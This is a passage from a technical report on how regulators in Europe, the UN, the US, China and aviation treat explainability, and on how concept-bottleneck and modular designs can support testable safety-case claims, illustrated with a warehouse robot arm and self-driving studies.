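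In the same month, Japan raised the harder case of end-to-end systems, which use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. In its paper, Japan credited them with responding flexibly to traffic and reducing the need for expensive detailed maps, but listed three concerns: limited visibility into how they decide, difficulty reproducing their behaviour, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Japan suggested that regulators first agree on the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own, and only then amend the rules.

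Under the mandate for the second phase of the UN work, any proposed requirement must be "performance based and technology neutral". A rule that every car needs a concept bottleneck would clearly fail this condition, but a rule that manufacturers must be able to establish why a car braked might pass, since they could try to meet it with a concept layer, by replaying the event in simulation, or in some other way. There is time to debate such rules, since GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the expected date for intermediate drafts and January 2029 as the deadline for final ones.

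Until then, the main aid to interpreting both texts will be a guidance document. It covers the structure of a safety case and the evidence for each requirement, but UNECE states that it adds no new obligations. Drafters resolved nearly 60 requested changes in July 2026. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that the responsible working party forwarded the revised document in September for consideration in November and possible adoption in March 2027.

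Guidance won't remove every gap. The United Kingdom pointed out in September that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. A manufacturer who wants credit for concept evidence should therefore agree with the authority in advance on what the evidence is meant to show, because the authority may otherwise accept the document without knowing how to use it.

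The UN forum has been cautious about AI for some time. UNECE records that in January 2024, delegates changed the title of a text on AI in road vehicles from "resolution" to "guidance document" to reflect its level of maturity. Canada and the European Commission thought the guidance document did not yet need endorsement, because it would have to follow technical progress.

### Road vehicles in Europe, the United States and China

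The European Union had its own rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN texts existed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out procedures and technical specifications for the type approval of these vehicles. The manufacturer presents a safety concept, a safety management system, test results and evidence that any simulation is valid. It also reports on the vehicles in use. The authority can examine how the manufacturer developed the system, but the regulation doesn't require a system whose inner workings people can read. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) helps authorities and manufacturers interpret the requirements. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into this framework.

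Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. The company that applies for authorisation becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and is responsible for how the vehicle drives. According to an earlier UK government policy paper, this could be the vehicle manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture. If a software company supplies the network and a carmaker applies, the carmaker needs access to the concept definitions and test data, because a statement that the network is "interpretable" would not be enough to defend a safety case.

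In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. "No unreasonable risk" is hard to write in that form, and Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy GTR 26 into its regulations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did ask for public comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), with questions about technical merit, conflicts with existing standards, effects on innovation, and supporting data.

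NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The possible chapters include safety cases, safety management and data recording, but not explainability. An American manufacturer could still use a concept layer to support a voluntary safety case, especially if it wants to use the same case abroad.

China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the Chinese delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. A safety case that satisfies GTR 26 may therefore need extra tests in China. For instance, the Chinese standard prescribes in some detail how a vehicle should stop when nobody takes over.

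### Explanations in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives explanations a more definite role. It published its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and a proposed third issue of its concept paper on machine learning on 3 June 2026. Neither proposal is binding by itself, but they indicate what an applicant may have to show.

In EASA's approach, AI assurance replaces the missing trace from requirements to code. Much like AMLAS, the second issue of the concept paper, from 2024, covers the component's development from requirements and data to verification on the final hardware. A readable concept might help at several of these steps, but the applicant still has to complete all of them.

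EASA also sets expectations for explainability, which depend on who needs the explanation. Developers, authorities and accident investigators need to understand how the model produces its outputs and why it sometimes fails. EASA expects the applicant to identify these people, establish what they need to know and choose methods that provide it. Pilots and air traffic controllers need what EASA calls operational explainability, meaning information that is clear, relevant to the task and available in time to act on.

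A system that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway might have a concept layer that reports "left edge visible", "right edge visible" and "threshold visible". An engineer investigating a 12-metre position error might want all three values for every frame, and the effect of changing each one. "Runway lost" may be enough for the pilot. An aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second covers 210 metres in the three seconds it takes to read a longer message.

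The pilot's message and the engineer's explanation also need different evidence. To show that the pilot's message works, the applicant could put pilots in a simulator and measure whether they react correctly. That experiment would not show whether the concept influenced the guidance. To test the engineer's explanation, the applicant would have to alter the concept or the picture and check that the estimated position changes as it should if the explanation is correct.

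Since 2019, SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint standard for developing and approving aircraft systems that use machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324). It concentrates on models that finish learning before they enter service. An applicant could use the standard to organise its evidence, but the authority would have to agree that following it counts as a way of meeting the rules.

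### Robots and machinery

The most important European law for the warehouse arm will be the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but they need an independent assessor, called a notified body, if machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers the arm's network, whose behaviour evolved during training but whose weights no longer change once the arm is in the warehouse. One could argue that the network is an ordinary fixed program, or that the law is aimed at behaviour that nobody wrote down. A manufacturer who relies on the network to stop the arm would be prudent to plan for assessment by a notified body. If a conventional laser scanner handles the stop instead, the manufacturer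 has a good argument that the network performs no safety function.

Two of the regulation's requirements come close to mandating a concept layer. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data are kept for a year in case an authority requests them. Where relevant, machinery with such systems should also communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what it is going to do and why.

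The arm might meet the second requirement with a display that reads "Waiting: person within reach", which operators would understand at once. But if the arm has a multi-task network, the display could be wrong about the reason, and the arm may have stopped because of a shadow on the pallet. Once the shadow moves, the arm could start again with the person still there. A safety case should therefore test whether detecting a person is what makes the arm stop, even if the operator asks only for a comprehensible display.

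The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These can include AI that serves as a safety component in machinery, if the machinery needs an independent assessment. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and stop the system.

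Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation. For the arm, good instructions might state that the network misses 10% of kneeling people and that "person within reach: no" is not permission to enter the cell, and show where the stop button is. Those facts would help a supervisor more than a picture of the network's internal activity. The act's separate right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to uses such as hiring and credit, not to a machine's movements.

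The act's requirements for high-risk AI in products such as machinery were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the consolidated text for the date and the act's treatment of machinery before they plan around Article 13 or 14. These articles don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but EU lawmakers have to take the act's requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. This is one reason EASA is working on explainability.

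### Regulating outcomes or requiring explanations

The UN rules are mainly outcome-based, so the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is safe but can choose how to show it. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), which grew out of an expert roundtable, recommends that AI systems be designed to explain specific decisions. Under this recommendation, investigators should be able to learn from the system why a car braked on an apparently empty road.

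Regulators have good reasons to let manufacturers choose their evidence. Designs change faster than regulations, and a rule written around today's concept bottlenecks might exclude a safer system that works differently. Requiring an interpretable model could also reduce accuracy, as it did in the experiments on bird photographs. And if a regulator required a reason for every action but accepted any readable text without checking it, manufacturers could comply by supplying a status line, and the regulator might learn very little about their robots.

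Judging a system by its outcomes also has a serious weakness, because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose careful drivers cause one serious crash every 10 million kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 automated cars, each driving 100 kilometres a day, would need 300 days without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. If the manufacturer retrains the network every 90 days, each version covers only 9 million kilometres. A version that causes serious crashes at the same rate as careful drivers would still have a 41% chance of causing none in that distance.

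This is partly why the UN rules don't rely on crash statistics alone. Japan's delegate explained that the rules depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Near-crashes and other warning signs provide evidence sooner than crashes do. A faithful explanation could too, because the explanation of a single event may show that a car braked for the wrong reason, long before that fault causes a crash.

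Suppose the car that braked on an empty road has a bottleneck with no side channel, and its log gives "pedestrian ahead: 0.93". Engineers can replace the value with 0.02 and rerun the decision part. If the car continues, they know the false detection caused the stop and can search for other pictures that produce it. If the car still brakes, the log was accurate but "pedestrian ahead" was not the deciding concept. A side channel would make the result harder to interpret.

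An explanation requirement would therefore be most useful if regulators also required manufacturers to test their explanations. Regulators could do this without prescribing a design. The manufacturer would state what caused a given action, predict what the vehicle would have done without that cause, and show by experiment that the prediction holds. Manufacturers of systems without a concept layer could attempt this too, for instance by removing an object from a recorded scene and replaying it. A concept bottleneck would make the experiment easier, but its designers would still have to show that "pedestrian ahead" responds to pedestrians.

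## Writing the claim the concept layer is meant to support

A manufacturer who writes "the model is interpretable" in a safety case has to replace that sentence with claims about safety that evidence could refute. The sentence leaves out who will interpret the model, what they will learn from it and which accident this will prevent, so no test result could show that it is false. The warehouse arm might satisfy it with a status line that is wrong half the time.

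### From "interpretable" to a claim that can fail

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a GSN template whose top claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in a given sense and context. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) explains that the context consists of a time, a setting and an audience. The writer has to argue that the developers chose the right method and that its results reach the right audience in the right setting at the right time.

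Suppose the arm has stopped and a shift supervisor has to decide whether to restart it. An engineer could reliably establish the cause by overwriting c1, the value for "person within reach", and rerunning the decision part, but the answer would arrive the next day. A display that reads "Waiting: person within reach" would be available in time, but it isn't a sound way to establish the cause if the arm has a multi-task network, because that network's status line has no influence on the motors.

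The claim also needs a pass mark. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) recommends that an explainability requirement cover who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form and detail, and how to verify it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that less detail may be better in an emergency. For the supervisor, the claim might be: "After an automatic stop, a shift supervisor at the cell can tell from the display within five seconds whether the arm detected a person, in at least 57 of 60 trials."

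Such trials wouldn't reveal whether the display is right about the cause. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation*, a guidance page from the University of York, therefore has developers check separately whether an explanation suits its audience and whether it is faithful to the model. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) more strictly requires an explanation to follow from provably correct models of the system and its context. The arm's decision part meets this requirement because it is one line of arithmetic, but the concept predictor doesn't, since nobody has a provably correct account of when c1 matches a person.

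Ward and Habli first ask why the project needs interpretability. AMLAS, as quoted by Burr and Leslie, has a related rule that interpretability can be a safety requirement only if it is clearly linked to a safety outcome. Burr and Leslie find this too narrow because people may want explanations for other reasons, such as informed consent, but the narrowness is useful in a safety case. The supervisor's claim meets the rule because somebody who misreads the display may restart the arm next to a colleague. To include the claim that engineers understand the network better, somebody would have to name the accident that this understanding would prevent. Even a claim that meets the rule is only part of the case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) concludes that explainability methods are valuable in a safety argument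 but can't assure safety by themselves.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

A concept layer could support at least six claims about the arm. The figures in the table are examples.

| No. | Claim | Wording for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traceability | Every safety requirement about people has a link to a named network output, its written definition, its training labels and its tests. |
| 2 | Diagnosis | After an unintended start, an engineer with the log can tell whether detection or decision failed, in at least 9 of 10 cases. |
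| 3 | Monitoring | When the network misses a person, a monitor stops the arm within 0.2 seconds in at least 60% of cases. |
| 4 | Perception | When a person comes within reach while a box is waiting, the network misses them in at most one case in 60,000. |
| 5 | Decision | If the concept values are correct, the decision part never starts the arm while a person is within reach. |
| 6 | No bypass | The camera picture affects the motors only through the concept values. |

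The traceability claim holds if the requirement, the labelling instructions and the tests all use the same definition of the concept. The evidence is a table linking the three and a reviewer's check of a sample of labels. If the requirement covers forearms but the labelling instructions cover only torsos, the claim is false. The links can't show that the network meets the requirement, because an output stuck at zero could have the same links, but they are often treated as evidence that it does.

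The diagnosis claim requires a log of the values that the decision part actually received, along with the picture and the version of the weights. Ward's *Interpretability techniques* gives a similar sample requirement, that developers can explain individual decisions to identify the cause of an accident. To test the claim, engineers could plant 40 faults with known causes in recordings and ask colleagues to diagnose them. Fewer than 36 correct answers would refute it. With two possible answers for each fault, guessing would give about 20 correct, and a second group without the concept values would show how much the layer adds. Claiming that the layer prevents accidents because it helps explain them would be overreach. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* separates projects that must explain an accident afterwards from those that can't permit one and so need to predict the model's behaviour.

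A monitor can reduce accidents only if it detects people whom the network misses, and does so in time for the arm to stop. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, checked object detectors against rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" and found that this could uncover a substantial number of errors in operation. Suppose the arm's network misses one approach in 1,000. A monitor that catches 60% of the misses would leave one approach in 2,500 undetected. The evidence should come from misses that the monitor's designers have never seen, and should include a count of false alarms. The absence of an alarm does not show that nobody is there, because a monitor that relied on c1 would miss the same kneeling worker as the network.

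All three of these claims could be true of an arm that regularly hits people. The perception claim is the first to limit how often the arm is wrong about people, and its wording needs the most care. Suppose the network processes ten pictures a second and somebody stands within reach for ten seconds while a box is waiting. If the network misses the person in 1% of pictures, independently, it has a 63% chance of missing them in at least one of the 100, and one miss is enough to start the arm. A network that is 99% accurate per picture would therefore start the arm in most such approaches, which is why the claim in the table is stated per approach.

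The tolerated rate should follow from the harm the operator is prepared to accept. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that safety cases for automated driving lacked this step. A case might have a crash rate at the top and the share of traffic lights detected at the bottom, with no argument for how detection affects the crash rate. Their template breaks the crash probability down by hazard. For each hazard, the writer estimates how often the dangerous situation arises, how often perception fails in a way that matters in that situation, and how often a crash results. The steps between these claims are mathematical, and only the claims at the bottom depend on generalising from tests.

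For the arm, suppose people come within reach six times an hour, a box is waiting half the time, and a fifth of unintended starts hit somebody. If the operator tolerates one contact in 100,000 hours, the network may miss at most

0.00001 / (6 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.0000167,

or one approach in 60,000. To support that rate with 95% confidence, the network would have to get through about 180,000 such approaches without a miss, which would take almost seven years at three an hour, day and night. The writer can find this out before anyone runs a test, and may decide to leave the stop to a laser scanner.

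The perception claim holds only for the conditions the tests represent. The evidence is a set of labelled approaches that is separate from the training data and includes enough difficult ones. Quoting an average from a convenient test set as the failure rate in the warehouse claims more than the evidence supports.

The decision claim is usually easier to support, and for the arm it takes only arithmetic. A decision part with ten hard concepts, which pass on only yes or no, has 1,024 possible inputs, and an engineer can test them all. Soft concepts pass on numbers, so they need a proof that covers the whole range. The claim is that the arm's decisions are safe if the concept reports are correct, and dropping that condition overstates it. The concepts must also cover what matters for safety. If someone is 30 centimetres outside the arm's reach and walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second,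 the concept layer correctly reports that nobody is within reach, and the decision claim holds. But the person will be within reach in 0.19 seconds, and the arm could still hit them.

The first evidence for the no-bypass claim is the network's wiring. Engineers can then change the picture while holding the concept values fixed, and check that the motor command stays the same. The usual overreach is to rely on the wiring diagram alone, since a soft concept can carry information that its name doesn't suggest. For example, the value for "box in view" might be slightly higher whenever a lorry is at the loading dock. This is called leakage, and it satisfies the claim as worded in the table because the information still passes through a concept value. A stricter claim would be that the picture affects the motors only through the facts that the concepts name.

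The arm's top goal doesn't need the stricter claim. If c1 is at least 0.5, the arm stays still for every possible value of "box in view", even if that value carries other information. An engineer who had tested the decision part only with zeros and ones couldn't rely on the arm staying still. Leakage would also matter for the diagnosis claim, because the log would show a box as the reason for a movement when part of the reason was the lorry.

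### Why the top goal needs perception, decision and no bypass together

The arm starts moving if y = c2 − 3 × c1 is above zero, where c2 is the value for "box in view". In every row of the next table, a person is within reach and a box is waiting, so the top goal requires the arm to stay still.

| Claim that fails | c1 | c2 | Calculation of y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 − 2.70 = −1.78 | Arm stays still |
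| Perception | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77 | Arm starts |
| Decision: training set the weight on c1 to 0.5 instead of 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 − 0.45 = 0.47 | Arm starts |
| No bypass: a side channel adds 2.50 when a lorry is at the dock | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 − 2.70 + 2.50 = 0.72 | Arm starts |

The case in the last row is the hardest to catch. The concept values are correct, the status line shows "yes", and the formula that an assessor would check is safe. Tests of the concepts and of the decision part by itself would all pass. A month of logs would show nothing unusual if no lorry came while somebody was near the arm.

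The same reasoning works with probabilities. Let m be the chance that the network misses a person in a given approach, d the chance that the decision part starts the arm despite correct values, and b the chance that something outside the concepts starts it. Then

P(arm starts while a person is within reach) ≤ m + d + b,

whether or not the failures are independent. If m is one in 60,000 and the engineers have shown that d and b are zero, the total is at most one in 60,000. If nobody has examined b, all anyone knows is that it is at most 1, and the inequality is useless however small m is. The bound also assumes that the camera and motors work and that the report is recent. Salay and colleagues write this kind of assumption into their template, as a condition that all other components operate as designed.

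Formal proofs about camera-guided machines rely on the same three claims, though the no-bypass claim is easy to overlook. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system in which a perception network turns an observation o into an estimate ŝ of the state, and a control policy computes the action u = π(ŝ). There is no bypass because the policy's only input is ŝ. If the policy were π(ŝ, o), an accurate estimate would no longer limit what the machine might do.

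Peper and colleagues also deal with a change of environment. They first calculate a lower limit on the probability that the system behaves safely, then use data from the new environment to calculate how likely their model is to still apply. A result for the arm might be 95% confidence that a second warehouse fits the model and, if it does, at least a 99.9% chance of a safe shift. If the second warehouse were much darker than the first, the confidence might fall to 40%. The 99.9% figure would stay the same, but there would be much less reason to rely on it in that warehouse.

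Such a proof is possible even if perception is imperfect. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts", which specify a range of outputs the network might produce in each situation. The range has to include the real network's outputs, at least in part of its environment, and the whole system has to remain safe for every output in the range. Engineers have used these contracts to prove that a car with camera-based steering doesn't leave its lane.

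For the arm, c2 can't exceed 1, so y can't exceed 1 − 3 × c1. The contract therefore only requires c1 to be at least one third when somebody is within reach. If c1 is 0.40, the arm stays still, but the status line shows "no" because it shows "yes" only from 0.5 upwards. That is harmless for the top goal but dangerous if a supervisor takes the line as permission to restart the arm or walk into the cell. The motors and the supervisor therefore need different perception claims, even though both depend on c1.

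### Representation and reasoning in a published safety argument

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, drew a similar line between perception and decision inside a single network. Their GSN tree for camera-based functions in cars supports the claim that the network is unlikely to contain systematic faults with three goals: the network performs safely on a representative test set, it is robust to small changes in the input, and "correct concepts and relations are used". They included the third goal because the possible images are too varied for tests alone to be convincing.

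That goal has two parts, representation and reasoning. For representation, the network has to use the essential concepts. A classifier for speed limit signs, for example, must detect digits and tell them apart. Engineers can look for the digits in the network's internal activity or train the network to represent them. For reasoning, the network has to combine its concepts sensibly. Experts can extract rules from the trained network and judge them. Engineers can also write down rules such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" and then either formally verify that the network obeys them or train it to do so.

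The tree's representation goal roughly corresponds to the perception claim, and its reasoning goal to the decision claim. A writer who adopts the tree would have to add a tolerated error rate to the representation goal. The tree also has no separate goal for the no-bypass claim. A network could represent every digit and combine the digits sensibly, yet still give the wrong speed limit because of a sticker on the pole.

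The paper's experiment covered only representation. Schwalbe and Schels trained a classifier to 98.2% accuracy on 15 classes of German traffic signs, five of them speed limits. They then trained a probe to locate digits from the activity of the third convolutional layer. The probe used a window of three by four cells, large enough to cover a whole digit, because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same. They scored the probe by dividing the area where the predicted and true positions overlapped by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1.

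For the digit 3, the best average score over ten runs was 0.473, which means that about 64% of each area would overlap if the predicted and true areas were the same size. The setup that achieved this used a probe that was first pretrained to distinguish windows containing the digit from windows without it. Without this pretraining, the best score was 0.325, using a different training objective.

Much of the score depends on the probe, so it does not show that the classifier confuses its 3s. With the same classifier and the training objective that gave 0.473, the probe scored only 0.094 without pretraining. A claim such as "the network represents the digit 3 with an overlap of at least 0.4" could therefore pass or fail depending on how the engineers trained the probe, so the writer should specify the training procedure along with the threshold. A high score would also not show whether the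 classifier uses the digit, because the probe only reads the activity without changing it.

Schwalbe and Schels called the experiment a minimal example and planned to move on to pedestrians. Schwalbe later adapted the method to full-sized object detectors and to parts of objects, such as eyes. The thesis also addresses reasoning, by building readable models that closely approximate a detector's internal logic. An assessor would still have to ask what the detector does when it disagrees with the readable model.

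### What to fix before testing

Engineers who see the test results first can always find a definition that the network passes. All the people whom the arm's network missed in its test pictures were kneeling. If the team then defined a person as somebody standing, the miss rate would fall from 0.5% to zero, and the kneeling worker would be in as much danger as before. The team should therefore agree on four things in writing before it runs the tests. For the arm, they might be:

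- **Concept definition:** "Person within reach" is true if any part of a person, or anything they are carrying, is within 2.0 metres of the arm's base. The arm reaches 1.5 metres, and the rest is a margin for movement and measurement error.
- **Operational design domain (ODD):** One cell with a fixed camera, lighting between 200 and 800 lux, and people in any work clothing who may stand, kneel or reach in from behind a rack.
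- **Tolerated error rate:** One missed approach in 60,000 while a box is waiting, with 95% confidence. An approach begins when somebody enters the 2.0-metre zone and ends when they leave it.
- **Who relies on the result:** The motor controller and accident investigators use c1. Supervisors use the display to understand a stop, but not as permission to enter the cell.

The margin in the definition has to allow for the network's error in locating people. Salay and colleagues quote a requirement that a car's pedestrian detector locate people to within 50 centimetres. An error that large would use up the arm's whole margin and leave none for a person walking towards it. The team would have to widen the zone, which would make the arm stop more often.

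Changing the ODD can be legitimate, but deleting the word "kneel" from the list would hide the hazard without removing it. If kneeling people are the problem, the operator can put a fence around the pallet to keep them out, but the fence then needs its own claim and evidence.

The team may not know who relies on the result until it asks. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* recommends consulting representative samples of everyone with a stake in the system. Its authors had earlier shown 16 people scenarios from nuclear sites and asked what they would want to know. A similar exercise at the warehouse might reveal that the night shift already walks into the cell whenever the status line shows "no". The operator would then have to stop the practice, or the safety case would need a perception claim for the status line itself, with its own threshold and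 tests.

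## Choosing the kind of intermediate representation

Once a team has agreed on its claims, it has to choose a design that can support them. Whether a design can do so depends mostly on how its concepts connect to the motors. If the motors depend only on the concepts, the design can support all six claims, although the perception claim still needs a great deal of testing. If the network computes the concepts alongside the action, or engineers extract them afterwards, the concepts can help with diagnosis and monitoring but can't guarantee what the arm will do. Engineers could use any of five designs to try to make the warehouse arm obey the rule "do not move while a person is within reach".

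### Concept bottlenecks

Engineers can train the two parts of a concept bottleneck, the concept predictor and the decision part, independently, sequentially or jointly.

In independent training, the concept predictor learns from pictures with concept labels. The decision part learns from the correct labels themselves, for example that a waiting box and no person means "start". The two parts only work together once training is over. In sequential training, engineers finish the concept predictor first and then train the decision part on its predictions, including the wrong ones. In joint training, both parts learn at the same time by minimising

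action error + λ × concept error,

where a larger λ makes concept errors count for more.

Suppose the arm's concept predictor gives c1, the value for "person within reach", as 0.30 for most kneeling people and 0.05 for an empty cell. With independent training, the decision part is trained only on zeros and ones, so nothing in its training ensures the right response to 0.30. With sequential training, it can learn to keep the arm still at 0.30, which protects the kneeling worker, but the status line still shows "no". With joint training, the concept predictor can change too. If λ is small, c1 may drift towards whatever value produces the right movement, even if that value no longer matches its name. Independent training is therefore the easiest to defend in a safety case, provided that engineers also test the two parts together.

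Hard and soft concepts involve a similar trade-off. Hard concepts make the decision part easier to check, but a cut-off at 0.5 would turn both 0.30 and 0.05 into "no", so the arm would start next to the kneeling worker. Soft concepts preserve the difference between these values but make leakage possible.

The effect of a bottleneck on performance varies by task. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks did worse than a multi-task network on birds and slightly better on x-rays. *Prism* (2026) reports no measurable loss in performance from adding a bottleneck to a game-playing agent.

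*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested a bottleneck of 643 concepts for driving. The concepts were traffic scenes listed by GPT-3.5 and descriptions that people had written for an existing dataset. A pretrained model scored how closely each camera frame matched each concept, and a second network used the scores to predict the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead. On highway drives, the average distance error was 0.97 metres with concepts and between 3.79 and 7.95 metres when the same network received ordinary image features, depending on the features. However, the steering error was more than ten times as large with concepts as with any of those features. On city drives, the concepts beat one of the three kinds of image features at both tasks and each of the other two at only one task. Because the results vary so much, a team can't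 use another project's results to estimate how much accuracy a bottleneck will lose.

This bottleneck also has a side channel, because the second network receives the car's recent speeds, steering angles and distances directly. Recent distances predict the current one well, whatever the concepts are. If the arm's decision part received the arm's recent movements directly, it could learn to finish a swing the arm had begun even when c1 was high.

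### A bottleneck in a self-driving car

Engineers can also add a bottleneck to a network that already works. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) does this with a motion planner trained on 80 hours of expert driving. The planner receives a description of the surrounding objects, generates several candidate paths and gives each a reward for how closely it resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

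Kenny and colleagues replaced the layer that calculates the reward with two layers. The first is a concept classifier for situations such as "close to cyclist", and the second calculates the reward from the classifier's output alone. They froze the rest of the planner and jointly trained the classifier to match labelled situations and the reward layer to choose the same paths as the original planner.

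In simulation, every driving measure stayed within 1% of the original. The concepts were much less accurate, with an average precision of 23% and a recall of 77%, so most of the concepts the classifier reported were wrong and it missed almost a quarter of those it should have reported. A planner that received only the information described by the concept names could hardly have driven so well with such inaccurate concepts, so the values probably carried other information too.

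The concepts were still useful to the safety driver who tested the car on private ground. The car kept stopping shortly before a pick-up zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display indicated "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, that concept's value fell and the car set off.

In another place, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone while the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped there again with a similar rise in the concept value, which ruled out the cone as the cause. Overwriting the concept value would have tested more directly whether the concept caused the stops.

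In the last case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist each time, but the value of the concept "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, so the driver began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. This caution was justified because the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and rule-based backup systems had stopped the car. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner's input had no suitable features for cyclists. The concept value was wrong about the road but correctly indicated that the planner was ignoring the cyclist.

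Kenny and colleagues then showed the three cases to 120 people online. Participants who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first impressions than those who saw generic explanations (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46). This supports a diagnosis claim about people's understanding of the car, but it doesn't show that a driver would intervene in time.

This kind of planner would add another condition to the arm's safety case. Suppose it generates three candidates, "lift quickly", "lift slowly" and "push the box", and the concept layer correctly detects a person for all three. The arm would still move, because the reward layer can only choose among the candidates. The team would have to show that "stay still" is always a candidate and gets the highest reward whenever a person is within reach.

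### Modular systems

In a modular system, separately built parts exchange information in a format people have defined, such as a list of objects, a map or a set of predicted paths. For the arm, a detector might output "person, 1.2 metres forward, 0.9 metres left". An ordinary program calculates the distance as √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5 metres and keeps the arm still because this is less than the 2.0-metre limit. A reviewer can read that rule and trace it to the requirement. If the program's only input about the scene is the detector's message, the no-bypass claim is also easy to check.

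Another module could predict movement. If someone is 2.5 metres from the arm and walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, they will enter the 2.0-metre zone in about 0.3 seconds, so the program can keep the arm still before "person within reach" becomes true.

The main danger is that the format leaves out information that matters for safety. If the detector reports only the centre of a person's torso, it might give a distance of 2.3 metres for somebody whose hand is 1.8 metres from the arm. The arm would then start with the hand too close, even though the detector and the program both worked as specified. Kenny and colleagues' car had a similar problem with the cyclist. The team should therefore test whole approaches as well as individual modules.

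*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the driving industry's move from modular systems to end-to-end networks, which engineers can train as a whole without designing intermediate formats by hand. A fixed format may discard information useful for driving, though how much this hurts performance depends on the system.

Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, trained a separate network for each concept, such as "red border" or "number 5", on German traffic signs. Their simplest method for identifying a sign compares the networks' outputs with a list of the concepts each sign should have and picks the closest match.

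This structure let Heidemann and colleagues identify a hazard before they had trained any networks. A yield sign is a triangle with no symbol, so it differed from most warning signs by only one concept. If a network failed to detect the symbol on one of those warning signs, the system would identify the sign as "yield". They replaced "triangular" with two concepts, one for triangles pointing up and one for those pointing down. The yield sign then differed from those warning signs by three concepts, and simulated concept errors caused fewer mistakes.

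Hard concepts can also reduce accuracy. In the experiments, the closest-match method identified 96.01% of signs correctly from hard (yes-or-no) concepts and 97.66% from soft ones. But a decision tree did slightly better with hard concepts, at 96.27% against 96.10%. A team that prefers hard concepts because they are easier to check should therefore try several decision parts before accepting a loss in accuracy.

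Separate networks are also easier to repair. Heidemann and colleagues retrained 4 of their 44 networks on pictures from other countries, which raised the closest-match result from 97.66% to 97.83%. The other 40 networks didn't change, so their individual test results would still apply. The warehouse team could likewise retrain the person detector on kneeling people without affecting the box detector, but it would have to repeat its tests of the complete arm.

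### Probes and sparse features

Suppose the arm's controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA) with no concept layer. Engineers can run it on labelled pictures and train a probe to predict the labels from its internal activity. This doesn't change the VLA, so its performance stays the same, but the probe might output 0.94 for "person within reach" while the arm swings towards that person.

Engineers can test whether the VLA uses such a concept by changing the activity and observing the action. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this without training a probe. Each layer of a VLA contains a step that adds up fixed vectors, each multiplied by the activity of one neuron. The researchers listed the words that each vector makes more likely and grouped neurons whose words shared a meaning, such as "slow".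 They then set the activity of a whole group to a fixed value while the model ran.

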